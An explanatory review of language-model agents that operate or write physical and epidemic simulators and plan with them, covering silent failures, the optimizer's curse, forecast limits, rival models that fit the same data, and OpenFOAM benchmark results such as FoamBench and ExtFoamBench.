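# Language-model agents that run simulations and make plans: how reliable they are and what hazards they add

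## What it means for a language model to simulate and to plan

A computer simulation steps a description of some system forward in time and records the result, such as how smoke spreads through a corridor, where trucks queue in a factory yard, or how many people are ill on a given day. It consists of a numerical model and a solver. The numerical model is the set of equations or rules that describes the system, in a form a computer can step through. The solver is the program that computes the results, such as OpenFOAM, an open-source package for fluid flow. Engineers and public health officials plan with simulations because a bad idea does far less damage on a computer than in a factory or a city.

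Building a good numerical model has usually taken an expert. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026) cites a 2025 panel that estimated AI was one to two decades away from being able to build a model and run experiments with it to answer a question. The paper also describes an AI system that, on its own, rebuilt a robotised welding workshop in simulation, checked the model and studied it.

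An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and deciding on the next step. The software around the model, which gives it tools, memory, checks and limits, is called the harness. With a suitable harness, an agent can read a solver's manual, write the input files, start the run, read the output and recommend a course of action. Whether that makes it a general planning tool depends partly on what "simulate" means, since people use the word for three rather different activities.

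### Three things people call simulation

In the loosest sense, a language model simulates when someone asks it what would happen next, or to answer as a voter, a patient or a foreign minister would. The forecast comes from what the model learned from text, not from equations and a solver, so nobody can rerun it with a finer time step to see whether the answer stops changing. Researchers also place language models inside games and virtual worlds to watch how they behave. *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models* (2026) distinguishes these sandboxes, which mostly test how the language model acts, from scientific solvers, which support controlled comparisons between settings.

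Text-only simulation matters for planning when the outcome depends on what people do. For example, people stay at home when deaths rise, and an epidemic model has to include a number for the size of that effect. *Agentic Framework for Epidemiological Modeling* (Datta, Guan and colleagues, 2026) presents EpiAgent, a system that writes epidemic models. In one of the paper's case studies, that number came from data on people's movements. A planner without such data might ask a language model to play the residents instead. Apart from cases like that, the evidence on planning comes mainly from the other two activities.

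One of them is operating an existing solver. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic disciplines, gives the simple example of ChatSUMO, which turns a typed request into keywords and runs scripts with them to set up a scenario in the traffic simulator SUMO. *Agentic Scientific Simulation* (2026) describes JutulGPT, an agent that Lie, Møyner and colleagues built around a simulator of oil and water flow in rock. JutulGPT does more than ChatSUMO, since it searches the simulator's documentation, writes a script, runs it and uses the error messages to repair it.

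The other is writing a new simulator and then running it. Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *WorldSolver*, define what the agent has to write in one line:

s(t+1) = Φ(s(t))

In a simulation, s(t) is the state of the system at step t, such as the position and velocity of every piece of a falling cloth, and the solver Φ turns each state into the next. The agent receives a fixed scene, fixed physical parameters and a description of the phenomenon in words, but must supply Φ itself. To do so, it has to choose the physics, express it mathematically and turn the mathematics into working code.

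The line between operating a simulator and writing one is blurry. EpiAgent fills in a code skeleton whose interface and fitting procedure the designers fixed beforehand. SimuLean, the factory simulator of Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, has ready-made commands for conveyors, vehicles and shifts, and the agent writes code only for what the commands don't cover. The more code the agent writes, the less of the software has been checked beforehand. SimuLean's designers check the meaning of each command once, in the platform. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira point out that every model an agent writes from scratch, by contrast, is new, unverified software. That seems right, but it covers only part of the risk, because an agent can also give sound software an incorrect description of the factory.

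### From a question to a course of action

Planning adds an action to the equation above. If a(t) is the planner's action at step t and θ is the model's fixed parameters, the state evolves as s(t+1) = Φ(s(t), a(t), θ). The planner runs the model with several candidate series of actions, each called a course of action, and compares the results. For example, a city health office may want to know how many hospital beds to prepare for an epidemic.

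The agent starts by identifying the quantity of interest, which is the output the user needs. If the user asks "How bad will it get?", that quantity might be the largest number of beds in use on any one day. The accuracy of a simulation means little until the quantity is specified. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) gives the example of a structural part, where a model's estimate of the maximum stress may be much less certain than its estimate of the average stress. Requests also tend to omit details the simulation needs. When Lie and colleagues asked JutulGPT for a reservoir with four injection wells and three producing wells, and told it to consult them on important decisions, it asked about porosity, viscosity, density and starting conditions, and proposed a default for each.

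Next the agent chooses a numerical model. For an epidemic, this means deciding which groups to track (susceptible, infectious, recovered, perhaps vaccinated) and which moves between groups to allow. EpiAgent represents the groups and moves as a graph and checks it before writing any code. Datta and colleagues found that without a library of epidemiology texts, the language model defaulted to the simplest textbook graph and often left out mechanisms that the scenario required, such as immunity that wears off.

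The next step is to set the inputs, which are the rates, starting values, boundary conditions and timetable of actions. The language model doesn't have to do all of this. *Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) describes a harness for simulating underground carbon dioxide storage. The language model extracts the requested values from the user's text, and ordinary code converts the units and calculates whatever follows from those values, such as the initial pressure. Ordinary code gives the same result every time for the same values, and an engineer can read it.

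Inputs that nobody chose are harder to deal with. In one of Lie and colleagues' runs, JutulGPT called a simulator function whose default setting made the fluids compressible. The agent never treated this as a decision, so it left the setting out of both its log of assumptions and its technical report on the model. A second agent rebuilt the model from that report and assumed the fluids were incompressible. Both simulations ran, but the water moved through the rock quite differently in each.

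If θ contains numbers that nobody has measured directly, the next step is to calibrate them, which means fitting them to observed data. An optimisation routine runs the solver repeatedly, adjusting the parameters to reduce the gap between the output and the data. In EpiAgent, this gap is the mean squared error in infections and deaths and in their changes from one time step to the next, and the agent cannot alter the fitting procedure. Similarly, in *G-Sim* (2025), the language model proposes the simulator's structure, a separate routine calibrates the parameters, and the model uses diagnostics from the fit in its next proposal.

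The solver runs the simulation and does all the arithmetic, which is the main reason to trust the result more than a forecast the language model writes in prose. If the run crashes, the agent reads the error message and tries again.

A simulation that finishes running still needs checking. The harness in *MarkovSim* (2026) has one layer of checks for whether the operations execute and another for the physics. Some physics checks are built into the solver. The simulator that JutulGPT uses completes a run only if mass-conservation errors stay below a set tolerance and the equations have converged.

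The agent then interprets the output, converting infections into hospital beds needed, and compares courses of action. Each comparison relies on a counterfactual scenario, which simulates what would happen if the city acted differently. Datta and colleagues kept the calibrated parameters fixed and varied only the scenario, simulating three booster-vaccination policies, each with a virus that escapes immunity a little or a lot. Infections fell as vaccination widened and rose with immune escape. A sound model should show both patterns, but a model that ranks the policies correctly can still be badly wrong about the number of beds.

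The published designs leave several of these jobs to people. In Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira's design, the human modeller is responsible for the question, the decision and the comparison with the real system, while the agent builds, tests and experiments with the model and reports its assumptions. Lie and colleagues also leave conceptual responsibility with the human. If someone who is not a modeller used a general planning agent in a hurry, the agent would in practice take over much of the work that these designs reserve for experts.

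### An epidemic model with one wrong number

The bed problem is small enough to work through by hand. Let S be the share of the population still susceptible and I the share infected. With transmission rate β and recovery rate γ, the equations are

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

This is the model that Datta and colleagues give as their canonical example, minus its incubation stage. The ratio R = β/γ is the reproduction number, the number of people whom one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. Dividing the second equation by the first gives dI/dS = −1 + 1/(RS). Integrating from the start, when nearly everyone is susceptible, gives I = 1 − S + (ln S)/R. Infections peak when S has fallen to 1/R, so the peak share infected is

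1 − (1 + ln R)/R

Suppose the health office asks for a transmission rate of 0.3 a day and a recovery rate of 0.1 a day, which give an R of 3 and a peak of about 30%. If the agent instead enters 0.2 for recovery, R drops to 1.5 and the peak to about 6%. The table also includes a case in which the agent keeps the wrong recovery rate and calibrates the transmission rate to early case counts. The last row assumes that one infected person in a hundred needs a bed.

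| | As requested | Wrong recovery rate | Wrong recovery rate, then calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate, per day | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Recovery rate, per day | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reproduction number R | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Early doubling time of infections | 3.5 days | 6.9 days | 3.5 days |
| Peak share infected | 30% | 6% | 15% |
| Beds needed at the peak, per million people | 3,000 | 630 | 1,530 |

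All three runs finish without an error message, but a hospital plan based on the second provides just over a fifth of the beds needed.

The two standard defences are verification, which tests whether the program solves the equations correctly, and validation, which tests whether the model matches the real system well enough for its purpose. The second run passes verification in the narrow sense. The code implements the equations, the groups always add up to the whole population, no group goes negative, and a smaller time step leaves the peak where it was. But the program has simulated a different epidemic from the one requested. A simpler check catches the mistake. The National Research Council calls it input verification, and it tests whether the data entered into the model are what the developer intended. Here, a person or a piece of code has to compare the 0.2 with the 0.1 in the request.

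Validation might also catch the error, for example if real cases double every three and a half days and simulated cases take seven. But calibration can remove this mismatch without correcting the rates. Early growth depends on the difference between the two rates, and a transmission rate of 0.4 with a recovery rate of 0.2 gives the same difference as the correct pair. The peak, however, depends on their ratio, so the third run fits the early data perfectly but still predicts a need for only half the beds. Datta and colleagues found a similar problem with whole mechanisms. In some cases, an epidemic model with an incorrect graph gave plausible curves because flexible parameters partly hid the structural error. An independent measurement of how long people stay infectious would help here, but more early case counts would not.

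A forecast can also fail when the agent enters every number as requested and the solver is flawless, because the model leaves out the fact that immunity wears off or that frightened people stop meeting. This is a failure of validation. Planning is especially prone to it because validation compares the model with conditions already observed, while a plan usually concerns an action nobody has yet taken. The National Research Council warns that the error measured under observed conditions may be a poor guide to the error in predicting the effects of an untried action.

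A silent failure is a simulation that finishes without an error message but gives a wrong or unrequested result. While Taverniers and colleagues were developing their harness, a user requested carbon dioxide injection at 2 kilograms a second for 1,460 days, followed by monitoring without injection. The generated inputs set the rate to 5 or 10 kilograms a second and never stopped the injection. The simulation still passed the mass-balance check because the amount stored equaled the amount injected. In *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026), a study of AI-assisted simulation of coupled physical processes, a wrong inlet velocity went uncorrected through thirteen prompts because no step required anyone to check it again.

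Tests that an agent writes for itself are a weak safeguard. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents that wrote programs for finite element analysis, which divides a solid into small pieces to calculate how it deforms. Some of these programs passed the agents' own tests but failed the evaluator's, often because the agents tried few cases or checked only general properties. In *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (2026), 42% of 134 test cases failed silently without an automated checker.

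Experts make such mistakes as well. When Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira compared the agent's model of a welding workshop with the published, expert-built one, they found an error in the expert's. It is therefore fair to compare an agent with the planner or modeller who would otherwise do the job or, in an office without a modeller, with the job not being done.

How useful such an agent is to the health office depends on its reliability, generality and hazards. Reliability covers how often a finished run answers the user's question, and who notices when it doesn't. Generality matters because JutulGPT relies on the documentation of one simulator and EpiAgent on a library of epidemiology, while a real emergency may come with neither. The hazards are that officials may act on a confidently worded plan with a wrong number in it, and that the person asking for the plan may mean harm.

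## What theory says about planning with an imperfect simulator

Testing plans in a simulation is quick and harmless. A health office can try a hundred vaccination timetables in a morning. More computing power also lets a planner search more widely, and sometimes a narrow search is what limits it. *IMWM* (2026) describes an experiment in which a planner used the true rules of its simulated environment instead of learned ones, while the size of the search stayed the same. The results barely improved, because the planner still failed to find good plans.

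Nobody knows the exact rules that govern a city, though, so any simulator of one is approximate. A wider search with an approximate simulator also finds more plans that look good only because of the simulator's errors.

### Why the best-scoring plan disappoints

Suppose a simulator is right on average but overrates some plans and underrates others. A planner who always picks the highest-scoring plan should still expect it to do worse than predicted, because overrated plans are more likely to score highest. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

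Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let each plan have a true value v and a score y. Call the plan with the highest score w and the plan that is really best b. Then

y(w) − v(w) ≥ y(w) − v(b) ≥ y(b) − v(b)

The left inequality holds because b is at least as good as w, and the right one holds because w scored at least as high as b. The last term averages zero because the simulator is unbiased for any plan fixed in advance. So the first term, the winner's score minus its true value, is at least zero on average.

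Its size is easiest to find when all n plans are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. Each score is then v + sz, where z is a draw from the standard normal distribution. The winner has the largest z but the same true value as every other plan, so its score is too high by s times the expected maximum of n draws. If F(x) is the chance that one draw falls below x, the chance that all n do is F(x) to the power n, which shrinks as n grows and pushes the maximum upwards. For ten plans, Smith and Winkler put the expected excess at 1.54s. An approximation that Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) give in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* is

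(0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

This comes to 3.24 for a thousand plans and 4.87 for a million.

The expected maximum grows slowly because it is at most √(2 ln n), or about 3.7 for a thousand plans. For any positive t, the exponential of t times the expected maximum is at most the sum of the expected values of exp(tz) over the n draws, which is n exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives an upper bound of (ln n)/t + t/2 on the expected maximum. This bound is smallest at t = √(2 ln n), where it equals √(2 ln n).

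The excess is largest when the plans are equally good. With three plans whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the excess is 0.54s and the planner picks the best plan 73% of the time. At two standard deviations apart, the excess falls to 0.21s and it picks the best plan 92% of the time. These excesses come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. The original article gave 0.22s and 0.05s because of a mistake in its simulation.

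Errors that all the plans share do much less harm to the choice between them. In Smith and Winkler's example, every plan for developing an oil field may rest on the same estimate of the oil in place. If that estimate is too high, all the scores rise together. The s in these formulas therefore covers only the error that differs from plan to plan, which the usual accuracy tests don't isolate. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) reports a planner that failed in 43 of 240 trials, 35 of them by walking into a hazard, because of noise in one variable that mattered to the decision. The model's total prediction error did not predict which trials would fail. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), planning over a long horizon with the two models that had the smallest one-step errors gave worse results than acting at random, although this was on a single navigation task.

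### Correcting the score

The standard remedy is to pull every score towards the average. Suppose the plans' true values vary around a mean m with standard deviation τ. The scores then have variance τ² + s², of which only τ² reflects real differences. The best estimate of a plan's true value is

m + k(y − m), where k = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Suppose the health office scores a thousand vaccination timetables by how many more hospital beds each would free than the average timetable. The real differences have a standard deviation of 10 beds, and the simulator's errors have one of 20. The scores then have a standard deviation of 22.4, and the winner should score about 72. Since k is 0.2, it will actually free about 14 beds. If the office had tried only ten timetables, the winner would have scored about 34 and freed about 7. The wider search therefore doubles the real gain, but it also increases the gap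 between the winner's score and its real gain from under 30 beds to almost 60. The curse is a stronger reason to distrust the winning score than to search less.

Shrinking the scores does not change the ranking of plans when every plan has the same error, but it can when some plans are harder to simulate than others. If timetable A scores 60 with an error of 20, and timetable B scores 30 with an error of 5, the corrected values are 12 and 24, so the office should choose B.

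Companies already correct the results of experiments this way. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, found that a version of the method reduced the bias in randomised trials at Meta. But a randomised trial measures real outcomes and provides an estimate of its own error. A simulator's s has to be estimated from another source, ideally past plans whose results are known. Ben-Haim objects to the remedy on this point, asking where the probability distributions come from. An agent in an unfamiliar emergency probably has no record of past plans from which to estimate them.

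It's tempting to estimate s by running the simulation many times, but this measures the wrong thing. Suppose the error of 20 beds combines random noise of 16, from chance events such as who meets whom, with an error of 12 in the model itself. Averaging r runs gives

s² = 12² + 16²/r

s is 12.1 after a hundred runs and still 12 after a million, because every run uses the same wrong equations. Running thousands of simulations overnight, as some companies advertise, may therefore not reduce the more dangerous part of the error. If the solver has no random element, rerunning it gives the same score.

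This arithmetic assumes a list of plans fixed in advance. An optimiser that adjusts a plan step by step can move towards plans for which the simulator's predictions are most wrong. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, measured this with a visual world model, a neural network that predicts the visual outcome of a robot's actions. The planner made up to 90 adjustments to bring a simulated ant closer to its goal. The real error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first ten adjustments and was 23.4 after all 90. The predicted error kept falling, and the gap between the two grew from 8.6 to 16.7. When given eight plans produced by such searches, the model identified the best one 12% of the time, no better than chance. It identified the best of eight recorded action sequences 27% of the time.

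Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, studied when more search helps a planner. They had the model score a known solution and checked whether that solution scored better than everything the planner had tried. When it did, the problem was the search, and making the search four times larger tended to improve real outcomes. The larger search brought no such improvement in the other cases. On one set of robot-arm tasks, averaging recorded demonstrations solved 127 of 168 tasks, compared with at most 87 when the model chose among the demonstrations.

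Neural networks of this kind can make large errors away from their training data, probably larger than those of a solver built on conservation laws. Code world models are programs that a language model writes and a planner then searches, and their errors might fall anywhere between the two.

### How far ahead a forecast can reach

In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting state grows exponentially. If the error begins at δ₀ and grows at rate λ, it is δ₀exp(λt) after time t. A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest one the planner can tolerate, Δ. Solving for the time gives the prediction horizon, which Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, write as

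T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 estimate that errors double every five days. That makes the error growth rate λ about 0.139 a day. If the planner can tolerate eight times the starting error, the horizon is ln 8 divided by 0.139, or 15 days. Halving the starting error adds only five days.

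In real weather, small errors grow faster than large ones, so better starting data extends forecasts by less than the formula implies. With a constant five-day doubling time, starting data ten times as accurate would add 17 days to the forecast limit. Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate that in the middle latitudes the same improvement would bring the total limit to only about 15 days.

Machine learning has made the limit on weather forecasting less clear-cut but has not removed it. Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, until its output matched what had happened, and got some skill out to 33 days. Because this required knowing the outcome, the result shows that such starting conditions exist, but not that a forecaster could find them in time. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*,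 found that AI weather models rival physics-based ones in accuracy but do not reproduce their rapid growth of very small errors. A planner who tests such a model's reliability by changing its inputs slightly could therefore trust its output too much.

Many plans, however, don't depend on the exact course of events. Someone designing a flood wall needs to know how often big storms come, not the date of the next one. In the previous section's epidemic model, halving the number of people infected at the start delays the peak by three and a half days but barely changes its height.

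### Models that agree about the past

Two versions of that epidemic model can also fit the early data equally well but predict different results from the same policy. A transmission rate of 0.3 with a recovery rate of 0.1 produces the same early case counts as rates of 0.4 and 0.2. If the city halves transmission while nearly everyone is still susceptible, the reproduction number drops from 3 to 1.5 under the first pair of rates, and the epidemic still peaks with 6% of people infected at once. Under the second pair, it drops from 2 to 1, and the epidemic doesn't grow.

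During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments had to act on estimates with this problem. A model from Imperial College London estimated that 3.1 million deaths had been averted in eleven European countries. According to *The coronavirus response*, the model attributed a large effect to lockdown but could not separate the effects of the other measures, because governments had introduced them so close together. *The SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic in High Income Countries Such as Canada*, a paper arguing against lockdowns, cites a rival model that, according to the paper, fitted the data better and put the figure at 132,400. That figure is second-hand and from a partisan source, so it isn't worth much as an estimate of lives saved, but it does show how far apart two fitted models can be.

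A better fit doesn't necessarily settle such a dispute. In *Inference on spatiotemporal dynamics for coupled biological populations*, an epidemic model reached a high likelihood with infections that lasted implausibly long before lockdown and suddenly became shorter afterwards. The researchers then held the duration constant, which worsened the fit only slightly. They needed knowledge of the disease to reject the first version, which an agent that ranks models by fit alone would have kept.

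### People who respond to the plan

People also change their behaviour because of the plan, or because of the same news that prompted it. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* applied three methods to US epidemic data and got quite different estimates. Methods without a comparison group tended to overestimate the effect of government measures, since many people had become more careful on their own. A planner who relied on those estimates would expect too much from the next measure.

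A simulator is less reliable against opponents, because they gain by making its forecasts wrong. For example, a customs team that can watch only one of two roads might have records showing 80% of smugglers on the north road. A simulation that holds the smugglers' habits fixed recommends watching that road every day and predicts an 80% catch. Once the smugglers notice, they switch roads and the team catches nobody. Choosing the road by coin toss each morning scores only 50% in the simulation, but it catches 50% on average whatever the smugglers do. More computing doesn't help unless the simulator includes the smugglers' reasoning, and the records contain only their responses to old patrols.

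### What planners can do about it

A common way to handle an imperfect simulator is to use an ensemble, running a plan through several models and seeing how much their results differ. *On the effectiveness of COVID-19 restrictions and lockdowns* recommends pursuing several kinds of epidemic model at once because none is best in every respect. In weather forecasting, ensembles average out random errors, and Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate that they extend forecast skill to about 23 days.

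Ensembles offer less protection against errors that their models share. If one language model writes ten epidemic models and uses the simplest textbook structure each time, all ten could leave out the same factor, and their close agreement would look like evidence that they are accurate.

Averaging an ensemble's predictions can also lead to a bad plan. At one bed per hundred infected people, as before, one epidemic model predicts a need for 630 beds per million people and the other predicts a need for almost none. Preparing the average, 315, leaves the city badly short if the first model is right. Halving transmission and preparing all 630 costs more but is tolerable whichever model is right.

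This is the idea behind robust decision-making, which looks for a plan that does acceptably under many models instead of the plan that does best under one. Ben-Haim's version starts from the lowest acceptable result, q, and asks how wrong the score can be before the plan falls short:

h = (y − q)/s

In the earlier example of timetables A and B, if the office needs to free at least 10 beds, A has a margin of 2.5 and B has a margin of 4, so B is safer. If it needs to free at least 25, the margins are 1.75 for A and 1 for B, so A is safer. The method needs no probability distribution, only a rough size for each plan's error. But it gives up some best-case performance, and it protects only against errors that somebody thought to include.

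Planners can also take one step, collect new data and then plan again. If the city halves transmission, infections double within two weeks under the first epidemic model but stay flat under the second. Data collected after this first step can therefore distinguish the two models, which early case counts could not do.

*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) compared planning once with replanning along the way. When each plan got the same amount of search, replanning succeeded more often on every task, though it used more search in total. On a maze task, replanning succeeded 89.6% of the time after scoring 1,920 action sequences, against 77.1% for a single plan chosen from 9,000. On a block-pushing task, the large single search did better, 67.4% to 36.1%. Planning once also did better on that task when both methods had the same total search, with 70 successes in 144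 episodes against 52, so fresh observations don't always make up for less search per plan. Retraining the model on new data also helps, though *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) found that it reduced the planner's exploitation of model errors without eliminating it.

### Which problems are left

The problems that none of the four limits rules out resemble ordinary engineering and operations problems. An agent that arranges machines in a workshop or chooses the width of a ventilation duct can often use measured parameters and well-tested equations. The options may differ by more than the simulator's error, the result doesn't depend on the exact order of events, and nobody is trying to defeat the plan. Even then, the commissioning office should shrink the winning option's score before using it in a budget.

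Epidemics, wildfires and city traffic are in between. Rival models and human reactions matter, but officials can often revise the plan as data come in. How much simulation helps then depends on whether the data arrive before the next irreversible decision. For example, if a hospital takes six months to build, officials have to start before they have the second week of case counts.

Planning by simulation is least suited to single, irreversible moves against an intelligent opponent, such as a military strike or an ultimatum in a diplomatic crisis. The planner has few comparable cases from which to estimate s, several models of the opponent fit the record, and the opponent may change course if it learns of the plan. Simulation can still help find ways a plan would fail, since a plausible failure is worth investigating even if the model is rough. A high score is much weaker evidence of how the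 plan would do in reality, and trying another thousand plans would mostly raise the top score rather than produce a better plan.

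## Tests of operating existing solvers

An agent that operates an existing solver has to describe the problem correctly in the solver's format, but experts have already written the equations and the code that solves them. Many of the published tests use OpenFOAM, a fluid-flow package that takes its instructions from text files.

### What goes into a fluid-flow case

An OpenFOAM simulation, or case, is a folder of text files. Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues (2025) say in *CFDLLMBench* that a case usually has six or seven configuration files, with 300 to 600 lines in total.

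The agent needs a mesh, which divides the space into small cells, and boundary conditions, which set what the fluid does at inlets, outlets and walls. It also has to choose physical models for the fluid's properties and for turbulence, which is approximated because the smallest eddies are usually too small for the cells to capture. The numerical settings include the time step and the rule for when to stop. After the run, post-processing computes the quantity of interest, such as the drag on a car, from the velocities and pressures in the cells.

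These parts depend on one another. *EasyFoam* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to simulate flow through a square bend. The inlet flow of 0.5 kilograms a second goes into one file, the viscosity into another and the end point of the run into a third. If the user wants a different turbulence model, the agent may also have to supply new starting fields and change how the case treats the walls. A new mesh can change which surfaces the boundary conditions apply to.

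The mesh was the main obstacle for early agents. In *OpenFOAMGPT*, Pandey, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave three OpenAI models six cases from OpenFOAM's tutorials, described only in words. The models failed in 14 of the 18 attempts, ten times because of the mesh file. When the agent could look up tutorial files, it set up all six cases. This result is less impressive because the test cases also came from the tutorials, so the agent could look up something close to the answer.

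### How the grading got stricter

*MetaOpenFOAM* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reported one of the first sets of scores. The system split the work between four roles, all performed by GPT-4o. One planned the files, one wrote them, one ran the solver and one diagnosed errors. The researchers graded each run from 0 to 4. A run that failed to produce a mesh got 0, one that reached its end time got 3, and only one that also met all the user's requirements got 4. A program could assign the lower grades, but a person had to decide whether a run earned a 4.

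Across eight cases with ten attempts each, 85% of the runs scored 4, at an average cost of $0.22. Four cases succeeded every time, while a heated cavity succeeded in only 40% of attempts. All eight were modified tutorial cases, and the grading didn't compare the computed flow with a reference solution.

CFDLLMBench added that comparison. It has three parts. The first is 90 multiple-choice questions on fluid dynamics, and the best model answered 92% correctly. The second is 24 tasks in which the model writes its own simulation program, and the best success rate was about 14%. The third, FoamBench, has 126 OpenFOAM cases. Of these, 110 are variations on 11 tutorials, and experts designed the other 16 to be unlike the tutorials.

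In FoamBench, a successful case has to run and also come close to a reference simulation. If y is the reference value at a point and ŷ is the agent's, the error is

Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σy²

and it must not exceed 10%. Because the formula squares the errors, this is looser than it looks. The square root of 0.1 is 0.32, so a typical error can be almost a third of the typical size of the field.

Even so, the scores were much lower. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the test, succeeded on 4.5% of the tutorial-based cases when it had to write everything in one go, and on 14% inside MetaOpenFOAM's harness. Inside Foam-Agent, a rival harness, 84% of the cases ran and 34% succeeded. Removing either the tutorial search or the role that reviews errors lowered Foam-Agent's score by roughly ten percentage points. Its errors could be basic. In one advanced case, it built the wrong geometry even though the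 request gave the size and position of two square obstacles in a flow.

MetaOpenFOAM's pass rate fell from 85% to 14% between tests that used different models, cases and grading, so the drop doesn't mean that the system got worse. Readers need to know what counted as a pass to interpret any pass rate.

### More finished runs, and more wrong ones

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards LLM-enabled autonomous combustion research*, tested an agent called FlamePilot on the 16 advanced FoamBench cases. All 16 ran and 7 succeeded (a success rate of 0.438). With Foam-Agent, 10 ran and 4 succeeded.

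FlamePilot is clearly an improvement, but it also produced more silent failures, which are runs that finish with a result outside the tolerance. It had nine, compared with six for Foam-Agent. Foam-Agent also failed to run another six cases, which its user would have noticed. The share of finished runs that were acceptable was only slightly higher for FlamePilot (44%) than for Foam-Agent (40%).

Xiao and colleagues argue that the grading is too harsh, because a point-by-point comparison can penalise a sound simulation for a slightly different mesh or boundary position. They checked FlamePilot's cases by hand, found the flows physically plausible, and judged some of the agent's meshes better than the reference meshes.

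They may be right about some of the nine, but FlamePilot's average accuracy score of 0.469 corresponds to seven full marks, one half mark and eight zeros. A zero means a squared error above 30%, so in those eight cases the typical error was more than half the typical size of the field. A slightly different mesh wouldn't usually cause that, although a comparison that matched the wrong points might. Plausibility is also weak evidence, as the epidemic with the wrong recovery rate showed.

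FlamePilot also had one trial against laboratory measurements. A researcher gave it a published paper on a type of low-oxygen combustion and asked it to reproduce the main case. The first simulation differed markedly from the experimental data. The agent then read more papers and proposed changes. The researcher chose two of them, an adjustment to a turbulence constant and a study of the inlet conditions, and also refined the mesh by hand. A few hours after the start, the simulation matched the data about as well as established simulations do. This is useful help for a specialist, but it doesn't test prediction, because the simulation was compared with the same measurements that prompted the adjustments.

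### ExtFoamBench

Yin and colleagues built a harder benchmark, ExtFoamBench, which separates the ways a simulation can fail. It has 100 tasks in ten families, including flow around an aircraft wing section and a car body, a supersonic jet, a nozzle, a rising bubble, a stirred tank and a pump. Each family has a baseline case and nine variants, which may change the operating conditions, mesh, physics, numerical settings or procedure. For example, one variant requires running the simulation at three mesh resolutions and comparing the resulting profiles.

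Each task has three checks, and missing evidence counts as a failure. The first, E, equals 1 if every required step ran to the end and 0 otherwise. The second, N, covers numerical soundness. The mesh must have no serious defects, temperatures and densities must not go negative, and the remaining errors in the equations must be small. The third, Q, compares the quantity of interest with a reference value. For example, the drag coefficient of the wing section must be within 5% or 0.0005 of the reference, whichever is looser, and the average speed in the stirred tank must be within 10%.

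For n tasks, the two headline scores are

execution completion rate = (1/n) Σ E

task acceptance rate = (1/n) Σ E·N·Q

The product E·N·Q is 1 only if the task passes all three checks. Yin and colleagues regraded the older FoamBench cases in the same way and ran four agents on both sets. One agent was their own EasyFoam, which works from a library of written instructions and repairs its cases.

| Agent | FoamBench completed (of 126) | FoamBench accepted | ExtFoamBench completed (of 100) | ExtFoamBench accepted |
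|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaOpenFOAM 2.0 | 36 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Foam-Agent | 75 | 5 | 27 | 0 |
| ChatCFD | 44 | 21 | 13 | 0 |
| EasyFoam | 123 | 52 | 72 | 6 |

EasyFoam completed 97.6% of the FoamBench cases and had 41.3% accepted. On ExtFoamBench it completed 72 tasks, of which 6 were accepted. Completion is also a poor guide for choosing between agents, since Foam-Agent completed far more FoamBench cases than ChatCFD but had a quarter as many accepted.

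The numerical checks identified few of the bad runs. On ExtFoamBench, 62 of EasyFoam's 72 completed runs were numerically sound, but 56 of those 62 still failed on the quantity of interest. Discarding every numerically unsound run would have raised the success rate only from 6 in 72 to 6 in 62. In 51 of the 56 failures, the agent produced the requested numbers, but at least one was too far from the reference. Some runs got the shape of a bubble wrong, and others got a flow rate wrong.

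Yin and colleagues tested whether the tolerances were too tight by regrading the same results with every adjustable tolerance doubled. EasyFoam's accepted tasks rose from 52 to 62 on FoamBench and from 6 to 9 on ExtFoamBench, where the other three agents stayed at zero. Of EasyFoam's 63 completed runs that still failed on ExtFoamBench, 58 had errors beyond even the doubled tolerance.

### What an acceptance rate of 6% measures

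Because the references are themselves simulations, an accepted task shows that the agent reproduced an expert's simulation, but not that either simulation matches a real pump or car. Yin and colleagues call acceptance a necessary baseline rather than a guarantee of physical correctness. It is much closer to verification than to validation, as defined in the first section.

A reference can also be too narrow. Yin and colleagues checked theirs on one task from each family. Repeating the reference run, or solving its equations more precisely, gave an accepted result every time, and changing the physics gave a rejected result every time. But the changes to the physics were drastic, reversing gravity for the bubble and multiplying the viscosity by ten in a channel. The check shows that the grading catches gross errors and ignores trivial differences, but not whether it accepts the work of a competent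 engineer who reasonably chooses a different mesh or turbulence model. One of the graded quantities, a measure of how finely the mesh resolves the flow next to a wall, depends directly on the thickness of the cells there. Some rejected runs could therefore be defensible simulations wherever the request left such choices open. Scores for human engineers on the same tasks would help to settle this, but Yin and colleagues give none.

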